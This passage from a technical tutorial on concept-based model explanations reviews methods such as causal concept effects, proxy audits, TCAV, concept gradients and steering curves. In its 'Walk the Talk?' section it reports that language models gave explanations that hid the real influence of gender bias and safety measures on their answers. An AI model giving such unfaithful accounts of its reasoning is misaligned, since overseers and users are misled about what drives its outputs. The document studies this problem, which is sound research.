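The intervention leaves all other concepts in the image unchanged, so the causal concept effect (CaCE) is the difference between two points on the direct curve. Their example is a bicycle classifier trained on street scenes where bicycles and cars tend to appear together. If removing the cars from the images doesn't change the output, the CaCE of cars is zero, however strongly cars and bicycles are correlated.

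To estimate the effect, Goyal and colleagues use a VAE whose decoder also receives the concept and the class as separate inputs. They compare two estimates:

- *Decoded pairs.* They draw random latent values, decode them once with the concept and once without it, and average the difference in predictions.
- *Edited real images.* They encode a real image, flip its concept label, decode it, and compare the prediction with the one for the original image.

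Goyal and colleagues tested both on images they had made themselves, so they could change the concept exactly and knew its true effect. In the first set, the classifier distinguishes horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept is whether the bar is red or green. In the second, it distinguishes bathrooms from showers, and the concept is an object pasted into the photograph. They varied how often the concept occurs in each class. The last column of the table is the difference between the average predictions for images with and without the concept, which is the conditional curve reduced to two points.

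| Images | Concept present in class 1 / class 2 | True effect | Decoded pairs | Edited real images | Conditional difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Rooms | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Rooms | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
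| Rooms | 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Rooms | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

The conditional difference is too high in every row. When 99% of horizontal bars and 1% of vertical bars are red, comparing red bars with green ones mostly means comparing horizontal bars with vertical ones.

Over the eight rows, the average error is about 0.03 for decoded pairs, 0.20 for edited real images and 0.25 for the conditional difference. Editing real images recovers only about half of the effect when the concept and the class nearly coincide, and in two of the four room settings it does worse than the conditional difference. Perhaps the encoder stores some of the concept in the other latent values, so flipping the label changes only part of it. The error in edited images is a problem for anyone who wants a curve for a particular patient or photograph, because decoded pairs start from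 random latent values and do not describe real cases.

On coloured handwritten digits, both estimates were within 0.005 of the true effects, which ranged from 0.058 to 0.094. A better generator gave more accurate estimates there too. Estimates from a VAE with a convolutional encoder, which suits images, were 8 to 49% closer to the truth than those from a simpler one.

These are easy concepts for a generator. The pasted object, for instance, always had the same size and position. Goyal and colleagues also tested a classifier that predicts gender from photographs of faces, with blonde hair as the concept. The true effect was unknown, so they compared their estimates with those from another generative model, StarGAN. Their estimates from edited real images were close to StarGAN's, at 0.513 against 0.523 in the most strongly biased setting. But they had also calculated the StarGAN figure by editing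 real images, so the two could share an error.

### What is lost when a curve becomes a difference

For the product model, x₁x₂, the curve of predictions against the condition c is 0.64c². If "absent" means one unit below average and "present" means one unit above, both predictions are 0.64 and the effect is zero. Moving c from 0 to 1 gives an effect of 0.64, and moving it from 1 to 2 gives 1.92. A single difference depends on the two amounts chosen, and it cannot show a threshold, a plateau or a change of direction between them.

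Goyal and colleagues extend their definition to concepts with several values by comparing any value a with a base value b. Plotting the effect for each a with b fixed gives the whole curve, shifted so that it is zero at b. For the coloured digits, however, they average the size of the change over colours and digit classes, which shows how much colour matters but not which colours raise the probability of which digits.

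If a generator was trained only on present-or-absent labels, the analyst can enter 0.5 as the concept value, but the resulting picture may not contain half of the concept because the decoder never received such a value in training. To plot a graded curve, the analyst needs graded labels or a latent value that someone has compared with a known scale.

### Auditing influence through proxies

An auditor may want to know whether a model depends on something it never receives. In the American practice of redlining, lenders used the postal code instead of race. The postal code is a proxy for race in a segregated city because the two are closely related. Deleting it from the data would remove the proxy, but also any other information it provides about a loan.

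Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, instead remove only the traces of the attribute from the other features. For an attribute with a few categories and a feature such as income, the steps are:

1. Split the cases into groups by the attribute.
2. Find each person's income percentile within their own group.
3. Replace the income with the median, across the groups, of the incomes at that percentile.
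4. Do the same for every other feature, run the unchanged model on the altered data, and measure how much accuracy falls.

Suppose the 70th percentile of income is $40,000 in one group and $60,000 in the other. Everyone at that percentile in either group gets an income of $50,000. People keep their rank within their group, but income no longer shows which group they belong to.

Adler and colleagues tested this on 6,000 artificial cases with three features that carry the same information: A, twice A, and minus A. A decision tree trained on these data used only A, and an earlier method, which measures direct influence by shuffling features, correctly showed this. When the audit removed the traces of A, half of the predictions were correct, which is chance level for two classes. When it removed the traces of either copy, 53% were correct, so the audit detected both copies as proxies. In census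 data that record education twice, once in words and once as a number, the audit gave both columns a score of 0.65, where 1 means no influence. The shuffling method gave them 0.98 and 0.92.

The procedure can also remove the traces partially, in steps from 0 to 100%. The resulting graph resembles a dependence curve, but its horizontal axis is the share of information removed, not the amount of the concept. The graph shows how much the model relies on the attribute and its proxies, but not whether more of the attribute raises or lowers the prediction.

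Adler and colleagues cannot guarantee that their method removes everything, because it treats one feature at a time. For example, two yes-or-no features might always agree in one group and always disagree in the other, with each feature equally likely to be "yes" in both groups. Neither feature alone differs between the groups, so the method changes nothing, but together the two features identify the group perfectly.

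Marx, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Influence*, use a learned representation that can deal with such combinations. They train three networks:

- An encoder compresses each case into latent values.
- A second network tries to predict the attribute from those values, and the encoder's training penalises it when the second network succeeds.
- A decoder receives the latent values and the attribute, and reconstructs the case.

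If training succeeds, the latent values contain no information about the attribute, so changing the attribute and decoding changes all its proxies at once. Marx and colleagues calculate the attribute's Shapley value for the decoder and audited model combined, but an analyst could instead set the attribute to a series of values and plot the average prediction for each.

That plot would be the conditional curve, with the uses and limits described earlier, because the latent values are independent of the attribute. Averaging over them at each attribute value therefore reproduces the real cases that have that value.

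The first test used a model that adds two independent inputs, x and y. The data also contained 2x, x², 2y, y² and unrelated noise. With a perfect representation built by hand, all the features based on x or y had the same influence and the noise had none. With a learned representation, the pattern was similar but less exact, and the noise showed some influence in individual cases.

A harder test used small pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts, and a classifier that recognises hearts with 97% accuracy. The audit correctly ranked shape first and found almost no influence from position, size or orientation. But its values for shape were far too small for a classifier that depends on nothing else. This error matters more for a curve than for a list of concepts the classifier might depend on.

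For a model that predicts income from census data, the audit found much more influence for sex than a direct audit did. Marx and colleagues warn that the influences of different attributes don't add up to the prediction, because each attribute has its own representation.

### Shapley values on latent features

de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data*, put several concepts into one representation and divide the prediction among them. To calculate a Shapley value for images, they take some latent values from the picture under study and the rest from another picture, decode the mixture, and run the model on it. With a handful of latent features, this takes far less computation than a Shapley value for every pixel.

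They checked the method on the same kind of simple shapes, using a rule that counts the white pixels in the top half of the picture. According to the Shapley values, the rule depends on the shape's vertical position and size and hardly at all on its outline, orientation or horizontal position, as expected.

They explained a network trained to predict whether people had labelled a celebrity's face attractive, which it did correctly 78.7% of the time. Gender had the largest influence of the labelled attributes, and women in the data were more than twice as likely as men to be labelled attractive. Age, glasses and blonde hair also mattered. An image that highlights important pixels could not have separated these influences, because they come from the same parts of the face.

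A Shapley value is one number per concept, so it has the same limitation as a difference between two points. De Mijolla and colleagues also showed rows of faces in which one attribute gradually changes, with the model's prediction under each face. These rows are latent dependence plots for single cases, and they identified the same important attributes as the Shapley values.

The representation can also come from a transformation with an exact inverse, which leaves no reconstruction error. De Mijolla and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split images into coarse and fine patterns. An ordinary classifier depended on fine detail that people barely see, while one trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to cause mistakes, depended mostly on coarse structure.

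*Latent SHAP* (2022) works without a decoder. It needs only a function from the raw input to the interpretable features, and it uses the statistical relationship between the two. This makes the method easier to apply, but correlated concepts may be harder to separate than with real edits to the input.

### Concept directions from a diffusion model

Diffusion models produce images by removing noise in many small steps, and the results are usually sharper than those of a VAE. Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Concept Directions from Diffusion-based Counterfactuals via Latent Clustering*, use one to find concepts that nobody has labelled. They worked with 29,468 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic categories and a network that classifies them:

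1. For each training photograph, generate a similar one that the classifier assigns to another diagnosis. The classifier's own output guides the removal of noise.
2. Encode both photographs and subtract one set of latent values from the other. Each difference has 4,096 numbers.
3. Scale every difference to length 1, and group those that point in similar directions.
4. Take the average direction of each group as a concept.
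5. Add a multiple of this direction to the latent values of new photographs, decode them and run the classifier.

One direction towards basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, produced a reddish centre with blue-grey dots. It raised the predicted probability of that diagnosis, relative to the photograph's reconstruction, in 83.6% of test photographs. For the six directions that Varshney and colleagues illustrate, this percentage ranges from 70.5% to 85.4%.

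These rates show that a direction found in some photographs carries over to others. They measure how often the probability rises but not by how much, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as a success. Plotting the average probability against the multiple in step 5 would give a dependence curve.

The names people give the directions are less certain than the directions themselves. The method looks for changes that alter the classifier's answer, and a person then describes the visible result. A direction could also include changes that affect the classifier but are too faint to see. A dermatologist who starts with a concept, such as irregular borders, would still have to check whether any direction represents that concept and nothing else.

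### Restaurant reviews and rewritten questions

For text, people can do the editing. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keeping everything else the same. Each aspect could be positive, negative or unmentioned. With the edits, the collection has 15,089 texts. Five people labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars.

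The effect of a concept on a model in one case is

f(edited review) − f(original review),

and the average over such pairs estimates the causal concept effect. Because people also rated the edited texts, an analyst can compare the change in the model's prediction with the change in the human rating.

The three levels also show that a concept can be "absent" from a text in two senses, because the text may leave it out or say the opposite. In an invented example from the paper, a four-star review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. The rating rises to five stars whether the waiter is removed or made friendly. It falls to three if the lobster is removed and to two if the lobster is made terrible. The analyst therefore has to say whether the curve shows the effect of removing a comment or of reversing it.

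Abraham and colleagues used the pairs to test several methods that estimate concept effects without edited texts. Most did no better than a simple baseline that finds another real review with the aspects the edited review would have, then compares the model's predictions for that review and the original. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) uses reviews sampled this way alongside the human edits. Matching takes little effort and every text is real, but two reviews with the same four aspects can still differ in length, style and much else.

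Human editing is slow, and language models can now do the same job. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) used one to test whether the reasons a language model gives for its answers match what affects them. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When Matton and colleagues swapped the genders and left everything else alone, it chose the 26-year-old, now a man, 30% of the time. Swapping the genders changed the result by 44 percentage points, yet none of the explanations mentioned gender. Most cited age, and even more cited character and skills.

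The full method works as follows:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and plausible alternative values for each.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed.
3. The model under study answers the original and the rewritten questions several times.
4. The effect of a concept is the average distance between the two sets of answer probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if they are identical. For the swap above it is 0.42.
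5. The second model records how often the explanations cite each concept as a reason.
6. The correlation between the effects and these rates, across the concepts in a question, measures how faithful the explanations are.

A few answers per question give unreliable estimates, so Matton and colleagues fit one statistical model to the whole dataset, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

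They applied the method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released by 2024. On questions designed to reveal social bias, the models' explanations left out the influence of bias and, unexpectedly, of safety measures. On medical questions, the explanations were misleading about which pieces of evidence had affected the answer. A model's stated reasons therefore can't replace measuring how its answer changes as the concept varies.

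The divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show which candidate gained. It also averages over all the alternative values of a concept. To draw a dependence curve, an analyst would keep the answers to each rewritten question separate and plot, for example, the probability of choosing a candidate against that candidate's age.

### When the edit changes too much or too little

The main objection to all these methods is that nobody specifies the edit feature by feature, as one can with a table of symptoms. The generator or editor may change other things along with the concept, or may change the concept only partly. In the four-input model, a generator that has learned that illness and medication go together might also raise x₄, giving a slope of 2.9 instead of the correct 2.4. A generator that raises only two of the three symptoms gives a slope of 1.6. All three curves are straight lines,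 so neither error is visible in the plot.

Both failures occur in practice. In a representation of handwritten digits that de Mijolla and colleagues used, stroke thickness changed together with hole size, and the latent value for writing style mixed up sevens and nines. Goyal and colleagues warn that a VAE may add cars when the analyst asks for bicycles.

Human checks can catch both. In CEBaB, the labels show whether the intended aspect changed and the other three stayed the same, so an analyst can drop edits that failed. But the labels cover only those four aspects, so they don't record other changes, such as longer sentences if reviewers write them when turning praise into criticism. Human checks are even weaker for images, where a model can respond to details that people don't notice.

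Classifiers can check many more edits than people can. The analyst trains one for each concept on real labelled cases, separately from both the generator and the model under study, and applies them to the edited inputs. The score for the intended concept should change by the intended amount, and the other scores should not change. If the change is smaller than intended, the analyst can plot the measured change on the horizontal axis instead of the requested one.

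The network that Marx and colleagues train against their encoder provides part of this check. They divide its squared error in predicting the attribute by the attribute's variance, and a result below 1 means that the latent values still reveal the attribute. But the encoder has learned to make that network fail, so a new network trained afterwards would be a stricter test. An independent check can also fail. If nearly everyone with glasses in the training photographs is old, a classifier for glasses may respond to wrinkles, and edits that add wrinkles instead of glasses would then pass the check.

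Goyal and colleagues add two tests with known answers. Changing the digit itself should have a large effect on a digit classifier, and they measured an effect of 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. Changing a randomly assigned label should have no effect, and they measured 0.003. Passing both tests does not prove that the estimate is right, but failing either would suggest that it is badly wrong.

Comparing two edited versions of an input cancels out changes that the editing process makes to every input. Suppose a model gives a photograph a probability of 0.40, its reconstruction 0.46, and the reconstruction with more of the concept 0.55. The difference between the two reconstructions attributes 0.09 to the concept. Comparing the last figure with the original photograph would give 0.15, which includes the 0.06 caused by reconstruction. The results on bars and rooms support this approach, since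 decoded pairs were much more accurate than comparisons between an edited image and its original. For text, the analyst can ask the editor for one version that changes the concept and another that rephrases the passage without changing it, then compare the two.

Comparing paired versions cancels only the effects of what both versions share. If the generator adds medication whenever it adds illness, only one version contains medication, so the measured difference includes its effect. Detecting this requires a label or a classifier for medication, so the analyst has to suspect beforehand that medication might change too.

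## Using the model's internal representation of the concept

If the model is a neural network whose internal values the analyst can read and change, the analyst can vary the concept without using a generator to produce a whole picture or text. The analyst finds the direction in which those values differ between cases with and without the concept, then moves the values along that direction.

A network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations. If a is the activations of one chosen layer and h is the function computed by the layers after it, the prediction is h(a). A random forest has no such layers, so these methods don't apply to it.

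### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector. To find out whether stripes affect a network's recognition of zebras, the steps are:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. Some of their experiments used as few as 30 pictures.
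2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations.
4. Take the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples, and scale it to length 1. This is the vector v.
5. For each picture of a zebra, calculate how fast the network's score for "zebra" changes as the activations move along v.

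The quantity in step 5 is the directional derivative

S = ∇h(a) · v,

where ∇h(a) lists the rates at which the output changes with each activation. The concept does not have to be an input or one of the network's classes, and the network needs no retraining.

The classifier in step 3 finds the direction that best separates the two sets of examples. Like factor-score weights, this direction favours the most precise activations, even if the concept moves others almost as much. The difference between the two sets' average activations instead reflects how far the concept moves each activation, and is usually the better choice for a dependence curve. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes a later method, by Schmalwasser and colleagues, that uses this difference.

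### What the TCAV score leaves out

Kim and colleagues combine the derivatives into a score for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). It is the share of cases in a class for which the derivative is positive:

TCAV = (number of cases with S > 0) / (number of cases).

The score depends only on the sign of each derivative, as Kim and colleagues note. It therefore discards the derivative's magnitude. We can illustrate this with the running example by treating the three symptoms as the activations, with loadings of 0.8 and v = (0.577, 0.577, 0.577), and counting all patients as one class.

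| Model | Derivative along v | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 1.73 for every patient | 1 |
| 0.001 × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) | 0.00173 for every patient | 1 |
| A smooth but steep step from 0 to 1 where the sum passes 3 | Positive for every patient, but tiny except near the step | 1 |
| x₁x₂ | 0.577 × (x₁ + x₂), positive for half the patients | 0.5 |

The first two models differ by a factor of a thousand and the third has a threshold, but all three get the same score. The product model's parabola gets 0.5, the value Kim and colleagues use as the null hypothesis in their significance test, so a strong dependence that goes down and then up looks like no dependence.

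Even the size of the derivative describes only the effect of a small step. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, point out that a high derivative could mean the prediction rises from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9.

### Kidney injury in intensive care

*Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) adapts the method to patient records, where a clinical concept often takes hours to develop. The network predicts whether an intensive-care patient will have an acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours. The data came from 47,296 adults in MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records, with 70,770 features for each hour. The network's area under the curve was 0.798.

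They defined each concept by a sequence of events:

| Concept | Cases with the concept | Comparison cases |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | Normal kidney function, then an injury of at least moderate severity | No recorded kidney injury |
| NSAIDs, a class of painkillers that can harm the kidneys | Normal function, then an NSAID, then an injury | Normal function, then an injury without an earlier NSAID |
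| Antibiotics, as a sign of infection | Normal function, then one of 18 antimicrobial drugs, then an injury | Normal function, then an injury without these drugs |
| Sex | Women who developed an injury | Men who developed an injury |

Mincu and colleagues matched the two groups on age, sex, length of stay, death in hospital and time until the injury. They built the vector in three ways: from the activations at the end of the time window, from those at every step within it, and from those at the end minus those at the start. The vector built from every step generalized best to other times.

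Matching the groups affects what changes when the analyst moves along the vector. In the four-input model, the difference between average inputs includes x₄, so moving along it gives the slope of 2.9. If the analyst matches the groups on x₄, the x₄ entry becomes zero and the slope is 2.4.

At each hour, the study measures whether the patient's activations have moved in the direction of the concept over the preceding hours, which indicates that the concept is present. It also measures the derivative of the predicted risk along the concept vector, which indicates the concept's influence. Mincu and colleagues stress that a model doesn't necessarily rely on a concept that is present.

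They first tested both measures on 10,000 artificial time series with ten features. There were two concepts, and each made a different set of five features start to oscillate at a certain moment and switched on its own label. The presence measure rose from negative to positive when the concept appeared. For the second label, only the second concept had derivatives clearly different from zero, which is correct. But this was an easy test because the two concepts shared no features.

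The results on patient records were mixed:

- *Kidney injury.* The derivatives were positive throughout. This was a check rather than a discovery, because the concept is nearly the same as the outcome.
- *NSAIDs.* The classifier did better than chance, but the influence on predictions was small. Either the vector missed the right direction or the network made little use of the drugs.
- *Antibiotics.* The concept influenced the predictions. However, the classifier was only 61 to 65% accurate, and the vector may also reflect how ill these patients were in ways that the matching missed.
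- *Sex.* No classifier did significantly better than chance. Mincu and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove that the network ignores sex, because the patients may have been too varied or the time window wrong.

The derivative of a predicted probability shrinks as the probability approaches 0 or 1. A patient whose predicted risk is already very high can therefore have a derivative near zero, even if the concept caused the high prediction.

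### Regions instead of directions

A concept activation vector assumes that a flat boundary separates cases with the concept from cases without it. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) explains why this assumption can fail even in a good classifier. For example, a network trained to tell tigers, zebras, lions and cows apart doesn't have to separate the striped animals from the plain ones with a flat boundary.

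For instance, a layer with two activations might place tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones. Both groups average to (0, 0), so the difference between their averages gives no direction.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the linear classifier with one that can draw curved boundaries. They call the part of the layer on the concept's side of the boundary a concept activation region. Their TCAR score is the share of a class's cases that fall inside the region. They report that regions locate concepts more accurately than vectors do, and that the scores agree better with human annotations of which concepts go with which classes.

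The TCAR score never uses h, the part of the network that turns activations into a prediction. If 99% of the horizontal bars in a set of pictures are red and a layer records colour, the score of "red" for horizontal bars will be about 0.99, even if the network doesn't use colour to make its prediction. A region also has no single direction in which the concept increases, so drawing a curve would require a further rule for moving cases into the region.

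### Concept gradients

Bai, Yeh and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Gradients*, also drop the assumption of a flat boundary, but they keep the derivative. They train a second network, g, to predict the concept, usually by starting from a copy of the original network f. Both are functions of the same activations. The concept gradient is

CG = (∇g · ∇f) / |∇g|²,

where |∇g| is the length of ∇g. It estimates how much the prediction changes per unit of the concept when the activations move in the direction that raises g fastest. That direction can differ from case to case.

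If f is Model A and g is the mean of the three symptoms, ∇f is (1, 1, 1) and ∇g is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The formula gives 1 divided by 1/3, or 3, which is the correct slope when every symptom rises by one unit. A concept activation vector gives 1.73, because it measures change per unit of distance.

Bai and colleagues compared the two methods on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as bill shape as concepts. They ranked the attributes by importance and calculated recall at 30, the share of the top 30 that human annotations also listed. Averaged over three network architectures, concept gradients scored 62.5% for single photographs and vectors scored 54.6%. For whole species, concept gradients scored 83.0% and vectors scored 61.3%.

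These gains are weaker evidence about dependence than they appear, because the annotations describe the birds, not the network. A method that only recognised which attributes a bird has would also score well. Part of the gain probably comes from better recognition, since the non-linear concept models were about 79% accurate and the linear ones 70 to 73%.

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) report a more direct test in *Concept Gradient*, an earlier version of the work. They trained a network on a target equal to 0.363 times one concept plus 0.227 times another, where each concept was a sine function of one input, so the correct slopes are known. The mean squared error of the estimated slopes was 0.0036 for concept gradients and 0.035 for the best of three vectors.

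The same version applies the method to tabular records of 1,700 heart attack patients, with 112 inputs per patient. The network predicts death, and the concepts are complications. A second heart attack scored 3.47 and chronic heart failure 3.27, while Dressler syndrome, which usually has a good prognosis, scored 0.32. The ranking mostly agrees with the medical literature, though a network can rank complications plausibly for the wrong reasons.

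As Bai and colleagues acknowledge, the main limitation is that a gradient describes small changes. Predicting the effect of a large change requires an actual intervention.

### Sensitivity along a path

Schrouff and colleagues replace the derivative at a single point with an average over a path. They choose a baseline a′, such as the activations for a black picture, and define integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) as

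ICS = [(a − a′) · v] × (average derivative along v on the straight line from a′ to a).

The first factor is how far the case has moved in the concept's direction, and the second is how much each unit of that movement matters. If the baseline is the case itself with λ units of the concept removed, a′ = a − λv, the formula reduces to

ICS = h(a) − h(a − λv).

For a patient with symptoms of 1.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the product model predicts 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. Removing one unit of the condition lowers each symptom by 0.8, so the prediction becomes 0.3 × (−0.3) = −0.09, a drop of 0.64. Using the derivative at the starting point would give a drop of 1.28, twice as much, because the slope changes as the symptoms fall.

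Schrouff and colleagues tested the method on the pictures of red and green bars that Goyal and colleagues had used, but made colour independent of orientation. The network recognised orientation perfectly on new pictures, and using colour would not have helped it. TCAV nevertheless indicated a significant influence of colour in two of the three layers. Integrated sensitivity was close to zero for colour and about +50 or −50 percentage points for orientation.

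TCAV can fail when a concept is irrelevant to the output, because a vector estimated from examples is rarely at an exact right angle to the direction that affects the output. The score is the fraction of cases with a positive derivative, so if a tiny overlap gives every case a derivative of 0.001, the score is 1. A slightly different set of examples may make the overlap negative and the score 0. Schrouff and colleagues observed this flipping for irrelevant concepts.

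In a network that recognises basketball, TCAV gave scores of 0.85 for gender and 0.91 for race. For both concepts, integrated sensitivity was indistinguishable from that of vectors trained on shuffled labels, though the researchers say this does not prove that the network is unbiased.

The method still depends on a good vector. When the researchers cut the number of examples per activation from 30 to 0.1, the measured contrast between relevant and irrelevant concepts fell from 45% to 15%. Large layers have thousands of activations, so 30 pictures in total may be far too few.

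Schrouff and colleagues also asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would label each of 40 pictures a zebra. Participants guessed correctly 69% of the time without explanations, 65% when they saw average concept scores for the class, and 82% when they also saw Schrouff and colleagues' scores for each picture.

### Vectors for continuous measures

Sorting examples into "present" and "absent" discards information when a clinician can measure the concept. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (2019) replaces the classifier with a linear regression, and the vector is the direction in which the measurement increases fastest. In microscope images of breast tissue, the concepts are measures of the size, shape and texture of cell nuclei, which pathologists already use to grade tumours.

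*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) uses the same kind of regression on a much larger scale. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, first scores each medical image for each concept, so the method can test tens of thousands of concepts without human labels. Errors in those scores carry over into the vectors.

Regression also gives the vector a unit. Suppose the fitted equation is

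measure ≈ w · a + b.

The unit vector is w/|w|, and moving t along it raises the estimated measure by t × |w|. If |w| is 0.25 and the measure is nuclear diameter in micrometres, moving t = 4 raises the estimated diameter by one micrometre. The horizontal axis can therefore show micrometres, which a pathologist can read, instead of distance within the network. Like the classifier's direction, this one still gives more weight to activations that track the concept precisely than to those that the concept moves most.

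### Drawing the curve

Once the analyst has a vector, drawing a dependence curve takes four steps:

1. Run each case as far as the chosen layer and record its activations.
2. Add t times the vector to them.
3. Run the rest of the network and record the output.
4. Average over the cases, and repeat for other values of t.

The curve is

F(t) = E[h(a + t·v)].

The derivative used in TCAV is the slope of one case's curve at t = 0, and integrated sensitivity with the baseline a − λv is the difference between the curve's values at two points. Plotting the curve shows thresholds and changes of direction that neither measure captures.

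As with directional plots in raw features, this shifts every case by the same distance. To bring every case to the same amount s, the analyst replaces step 2 with

a + (s − a · v)v,

which sets the component along v to s and leaves the rest of the activations alone.

The spread of a · v among real cases helps determine how far to extend the curve. For the three symptoms, its standard deviation is 1.51, so t = 3 moves an average patient about two standard deviations above the mean, where real patients are rare, and t = 10 moves them to a value no real patient has.

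### Curves from language models

Most of the recent experiments of this kind use steering, which means adding a vector to a language model's activations while it answers a question. Researchers usually steer a model to control it rather than to explain it, but plotting the answers against the strength of the vector gives a dependence curve.

The output can be a number from inside the model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the difference between the model's scores for an answer that shows a behaviour and one that does not. It averages this difference over test questions at each of seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fits a straight line and calls the slope steerability. Unlike TCAV, the slope measures the size of the effect, but it does not capture the curve's shape, so the product model's curve of 0.64 + 0.64t² would have a steerability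 of zero. The paper also counts the questions on which steering pushes the answer the wrong way. An average curve hides these, just as a partial dependence plot hides diverging ICE curves.

Open-ended answers have to be rated. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) used automated evaluators to score how strongly answers expressed a trait at steering strengths from 1 to 20. Expression rose to a peak at low to moderate strengths, then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths.

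An incoherent answer cannot express a trait, so beyond its peak the trait curve increasingly measures damage to the model, and its fall does not show that too much of the concept reduces the behaviour. Plotting coherence on the same axis shows where this damage begins. Without the coherence curve, an inverted U caused by damage looks the same as a genuine one.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) plots sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, against the strength of vectors for critical roles such as a devil's advocate, with ten random vectors for comparison. In one model, Gemma, the critical-role vectors reduced sycophancy clearly more than the random vectors at a strength of 1,000, and the gap was largest at 2,000. In another, Qwen, the curve was steeper, and some vectors already degraded the answers at a strength of 500 in either direction. The same strength can therefore have different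 effects in different models.

The suitable range of steering strengths can also differ between layers of one model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) steers with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate components. It set the strength of each push by multiplying a coefficient by the typical length of the layer's activations. In a model with 2 billion parameters, that length was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, near the output. The same coefficients therefore pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24, and the model's output became incoherent. In a model with 9 billion parameters, most features at a late layer needed larger coefficients than the experiment had tried. An analyst should choose the range separately for each layer, and a flat curve may only mean that the range was too short.

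Real activations may also lie along a curved surface, and moving them far in a straight line would then take them off it. *Curveball Steering* (2026) follows curved paths instead and finds them most effective where the surface is strongly curved. Part of the evidence comes from a linear classifier that checks whether the final layer's activations have moved towards the target behaviour. A change in the classifier's score shows that the activations moved, but not that the model's answers changed.

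### Readable and used

Two claims about a concept are easy to confuse. A concept is readable from a layer if a classifier can recover it from the activations, and it is used if the output depends on it. The tests in this section support one claim or the other:

| Test | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of a concept classifier on new cases, compared with one trained on shuffled labels | Readable |
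| Share of a class's cases inside the concept's region (TCAR) | Readable |
| Derivative of the output along the vector | Used, for small changes |
| Curve from adding the vector, compared with random vectors of the same length | Used, over the range of the curve |
| Change in the output after removing the concept's component from real cases | Used, in those cases |

The coloured bars are a clear case of a readable concept that the network does not use. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found similar cases in language models. For a given answer, it takes the average activations on prompts with that answer and subtracts the average activations on other prompts. It then adds this difference, the steering vector, to the activations on the other prompts and measures how much the answer's probability changes. Some concepts were present in a layer, but adding their vectors had no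 effect.

The explanation given there is that the last step from activations to words is roughly linear, so adding a vector changes the answer only if this step translates the vector into the right words. A score for how well the step translates a vector, measured in Gemma, predicted the effect of steering in two other models with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88. But later layers can still transform information that the last step can't translate directly, so finding that a vector added at one layer has no effect on one answer doesn't prove that the network never uses the concept.

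An effect on the output can also be misleading. In the four-input model, suppose x₄ is age and the prediction is just x₄, so the model ignores every symptom. A classifier for the condition gives some weight to age because older patients are more often ill. Its vector is (0.57, 0.57, 0.57, 0.17), so the derivative is 0.17 for every patient and the TCAV score is 1. Training the classifier on patients matched for age would reduce the last entry and the derivative to zero.

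Even with a clean vector, a large push may produce behaviour that never occurs with real inputs. Removing the concept avoids this because it tests how the network uses the amount of the concept already present in each case. Schrouff and colleagues do the removal with a baseline that moves each case's activations onto the classifier's boundary. If the predictions hardly change, the network may still use the concept, because many directions in a large layer can carry the same information and the analyst has removed only one. The analyst can check for this by training a new classifier on the altered activations. If it still recovers the concept, the removal was incomplete.

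## Checking the curve and recognising its failures

Every method described so far returns a curve, even when the curve is wrong or misleading. A good first check is to run the whole procedure on functions whose curves are already known, such as the sum of the three symptoms and the product x₁x₂. If the code mistakenly shifts every patient by the same distance instead of bringing everyone to the same amount, the curve for the product will be wrong, even though the curve for the sum will still be right.

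If the procedure passes, the analyst can turn to the real model.

### Data support

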